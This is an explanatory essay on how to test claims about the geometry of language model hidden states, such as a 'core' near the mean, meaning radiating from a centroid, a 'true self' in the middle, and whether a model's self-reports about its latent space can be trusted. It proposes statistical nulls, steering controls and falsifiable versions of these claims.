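The nearest state lies 5.1 from the mean. In 1,000 samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, the nearest lies between 6.0 and 6.4 from the mean. In an untrained copy of the network, the nearest state falls within the range for its own Gaussian. Of the hundred states nearest to the mean in the trained network, 70 are also among the hundred deepest, and most of those 70 come from commas and line breaks. The distribution of the trained network's states is therefore slightly unusual near its centre, which supports a modest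 statistical claim but not yet the causal one.

The researchers then turn the state 30 degrees towards the mean, which leaves it 23 degrees from the mean's direction. This shrinks the part of the state that is specific to its text from 8 to 3.9 (10 × sin 23°). An equal turn in an unrelated direction would shrink that part only to 6.9, so the researchers add a control that also cuts it to 3.9 but fills the gap with material from another text. This control requires a 48-degree turn. They also turn states away from the mean to find out whether the model is sensitive to the central region or just to the whole axis.

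The table gives three possible outcomes, as the median Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Move | Supports the claim | Refutes it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° towards the mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30° in a random direction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30° along a difference between two other real states | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 30° away from the mean | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 48°, with equal erasure and foreign material | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.20 |

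The mean has nine times the effect of random directions in every column, so a test with only that control would always seem to succeed. In the column that refutes the claim, an ordinary difference between real states has at least as much effect as the mean, although it erases less. In the last column, the mean has more effect than the equal turns but not more than the control for erasure. The loss of specific content may therefore explain the mean's effect, but the erasure control also involves a larger turn, so the comparison is inconclusive. The mean has more effect than every control only in the first column, where one of the controls disturbs the state more than the mean does.

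Even this result would apply to only one model. If it recurred in three retrained copies but in only two of six model families, the claim would hold for those two families but not for transformers in general.

### When a claim remains a metaphor

Some claims cannot be tested because it is unclear which space they are about. In *Language is our latent space*, Evans proposes that words are people's embeddings and language is their latent space. This version has no vectors or distances to measure, and Evans admits to having no testable predictions. The comparison may still be a helpful way to think about language.

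Other claims mention the model's own space but predict nothing that a simpler account does not. In the forum thread *LLM "curving" via prompting*, a user who had written prompts about fields and self-organization asked whether they perturbed the "manifold" or only changed the style. A respondent recommended first assuming that only the style had changed. Every prompt alters hidden states, so in one sense the prompts did perturb something. To support a stronger claim, the user would have to name a geometric change that the physics vocabulary should cause but an ordinary request for the same style should not.

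People can also protect a claim from refutation by changing its meaning. Suppose someone says that GPT-J's core is the centroid of its token embeddings, and a critic replies that the tokens nearest the centroid are mostly ones the model barely learned. The proponent then redefines the core as the mean hidden state and, after a steering test fails, as a deeper principle behind all the layers. A new definition is acceptable, but the old claim should then count as refuted, and the new one needs its own evidence.

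Papers can use the same word for different things. *There are walls in language models* calls its groups of hidden states basins but says that they are not dynamical attractors, while Finlayson and colleagues use the word for regions that attract hidden states over successive layers. Evidence for one kind of basin is therefore not evidence for the other.

### Three common statements

*Are embedding spaces adapting to latent manifolds* argues that a model must contain a "self-patch", a dense basin of activations that represents, among other things, the model's beliefs about its own competence, and it warns of a persistent core. These claims could fail separately, so each needs its own test. To test the link with competence, one could find the directions at a given layer that best predict whether the model's answer will be correct, then remove them. If the link exists, the model should become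 worse at judging its own answers but not at answering, compared with a control that removes equally strong directions for other properties. Testing density requires a comparison with the Gaussian null, and testing persistence requires a comparison before and after further training.

A core could also mean a small set of representations that many computations use. The J-space experiments tested such a claim without assuming that the space has a geometric center.

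The claim that meaning radiates from the centre is false if it means that a model's computation begins at a centre and spreads outwards, because the computation at each position begins with that token's embedding. Watkins's idea of meanings in shells around GPT-J's centroid suggests a better version of the claim, that general words lie closer to the centre than specific ones. To test this, one could take chains such as "animal", "dog" and "spaniel" from a dictionary and check whether distance from the centroid increases along them among words of similar frequency. If distance increased just as much from randomly chosen reference points, the centroid would have no special role.

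In another version of the claim, the direction from the centre determines the topic and the distance determines its strength. If so, a word should keep its meaning farther along a ray from the centre than along rays that reach the same word from other starting points.

To test the claim that "the model's true self lies in the middle", one can replace "true self" with "functional self", the term *On the functional self of LLMs* uses for the persistent cluster that training produces. The paper reserves "persona" for shallower, usually temporary patterns that a prompt can induce. One can measure which values and habits survive many prompts, jailbreaks and rounds of further training. Whether the corresponding hidden states lie in the middle is a separate question, and the answer depends on the set of characters used to find the middle. Anthropic's statement that post-training places the assistant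 "center stage" describes the assistant's role. The assistant's measured position was near one end of the persona map's main axis.

The word "true" adds nothing measurable. If the persistent traits turned out to lie at the edge, someone could still reply that the true self was something else.

### Asking the model

A chatbot will readily describe its latent space and may well describe a glowing core. Its training text contains many articles about latent spaces and many stories about inner selves, and mentioning a centre in the prompt makes the chatbot more likely to describe one.

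More basically, the mean of a cloud depends on hidden states from thousands of texts, but a model answering a question has only those from the current conversation. Training might have left some information about the whole cloud in the weights, but next-token prediction does not reward a model for describing its own geometry correctly.

Adding the same large vector to every unembedding row of an untied model moves the centroid of the rows far away but doesn't change the model's output probabilities. The model would therefore describe its "centre" exactly as before, so its description can't be a measurement of where that centroid is.

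Some self-reports are still useful. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) argues that models can monitor and control some of their internal activations, and Claude could often name a concept that researchers had injected into its hidden states. Researchers can check such reports because they concern a present state that the researchers changed on purpose. A report about a central region could be equally trustworthy if it changed correctly when researchers moved the region and stayed the same when they only reworded the question.
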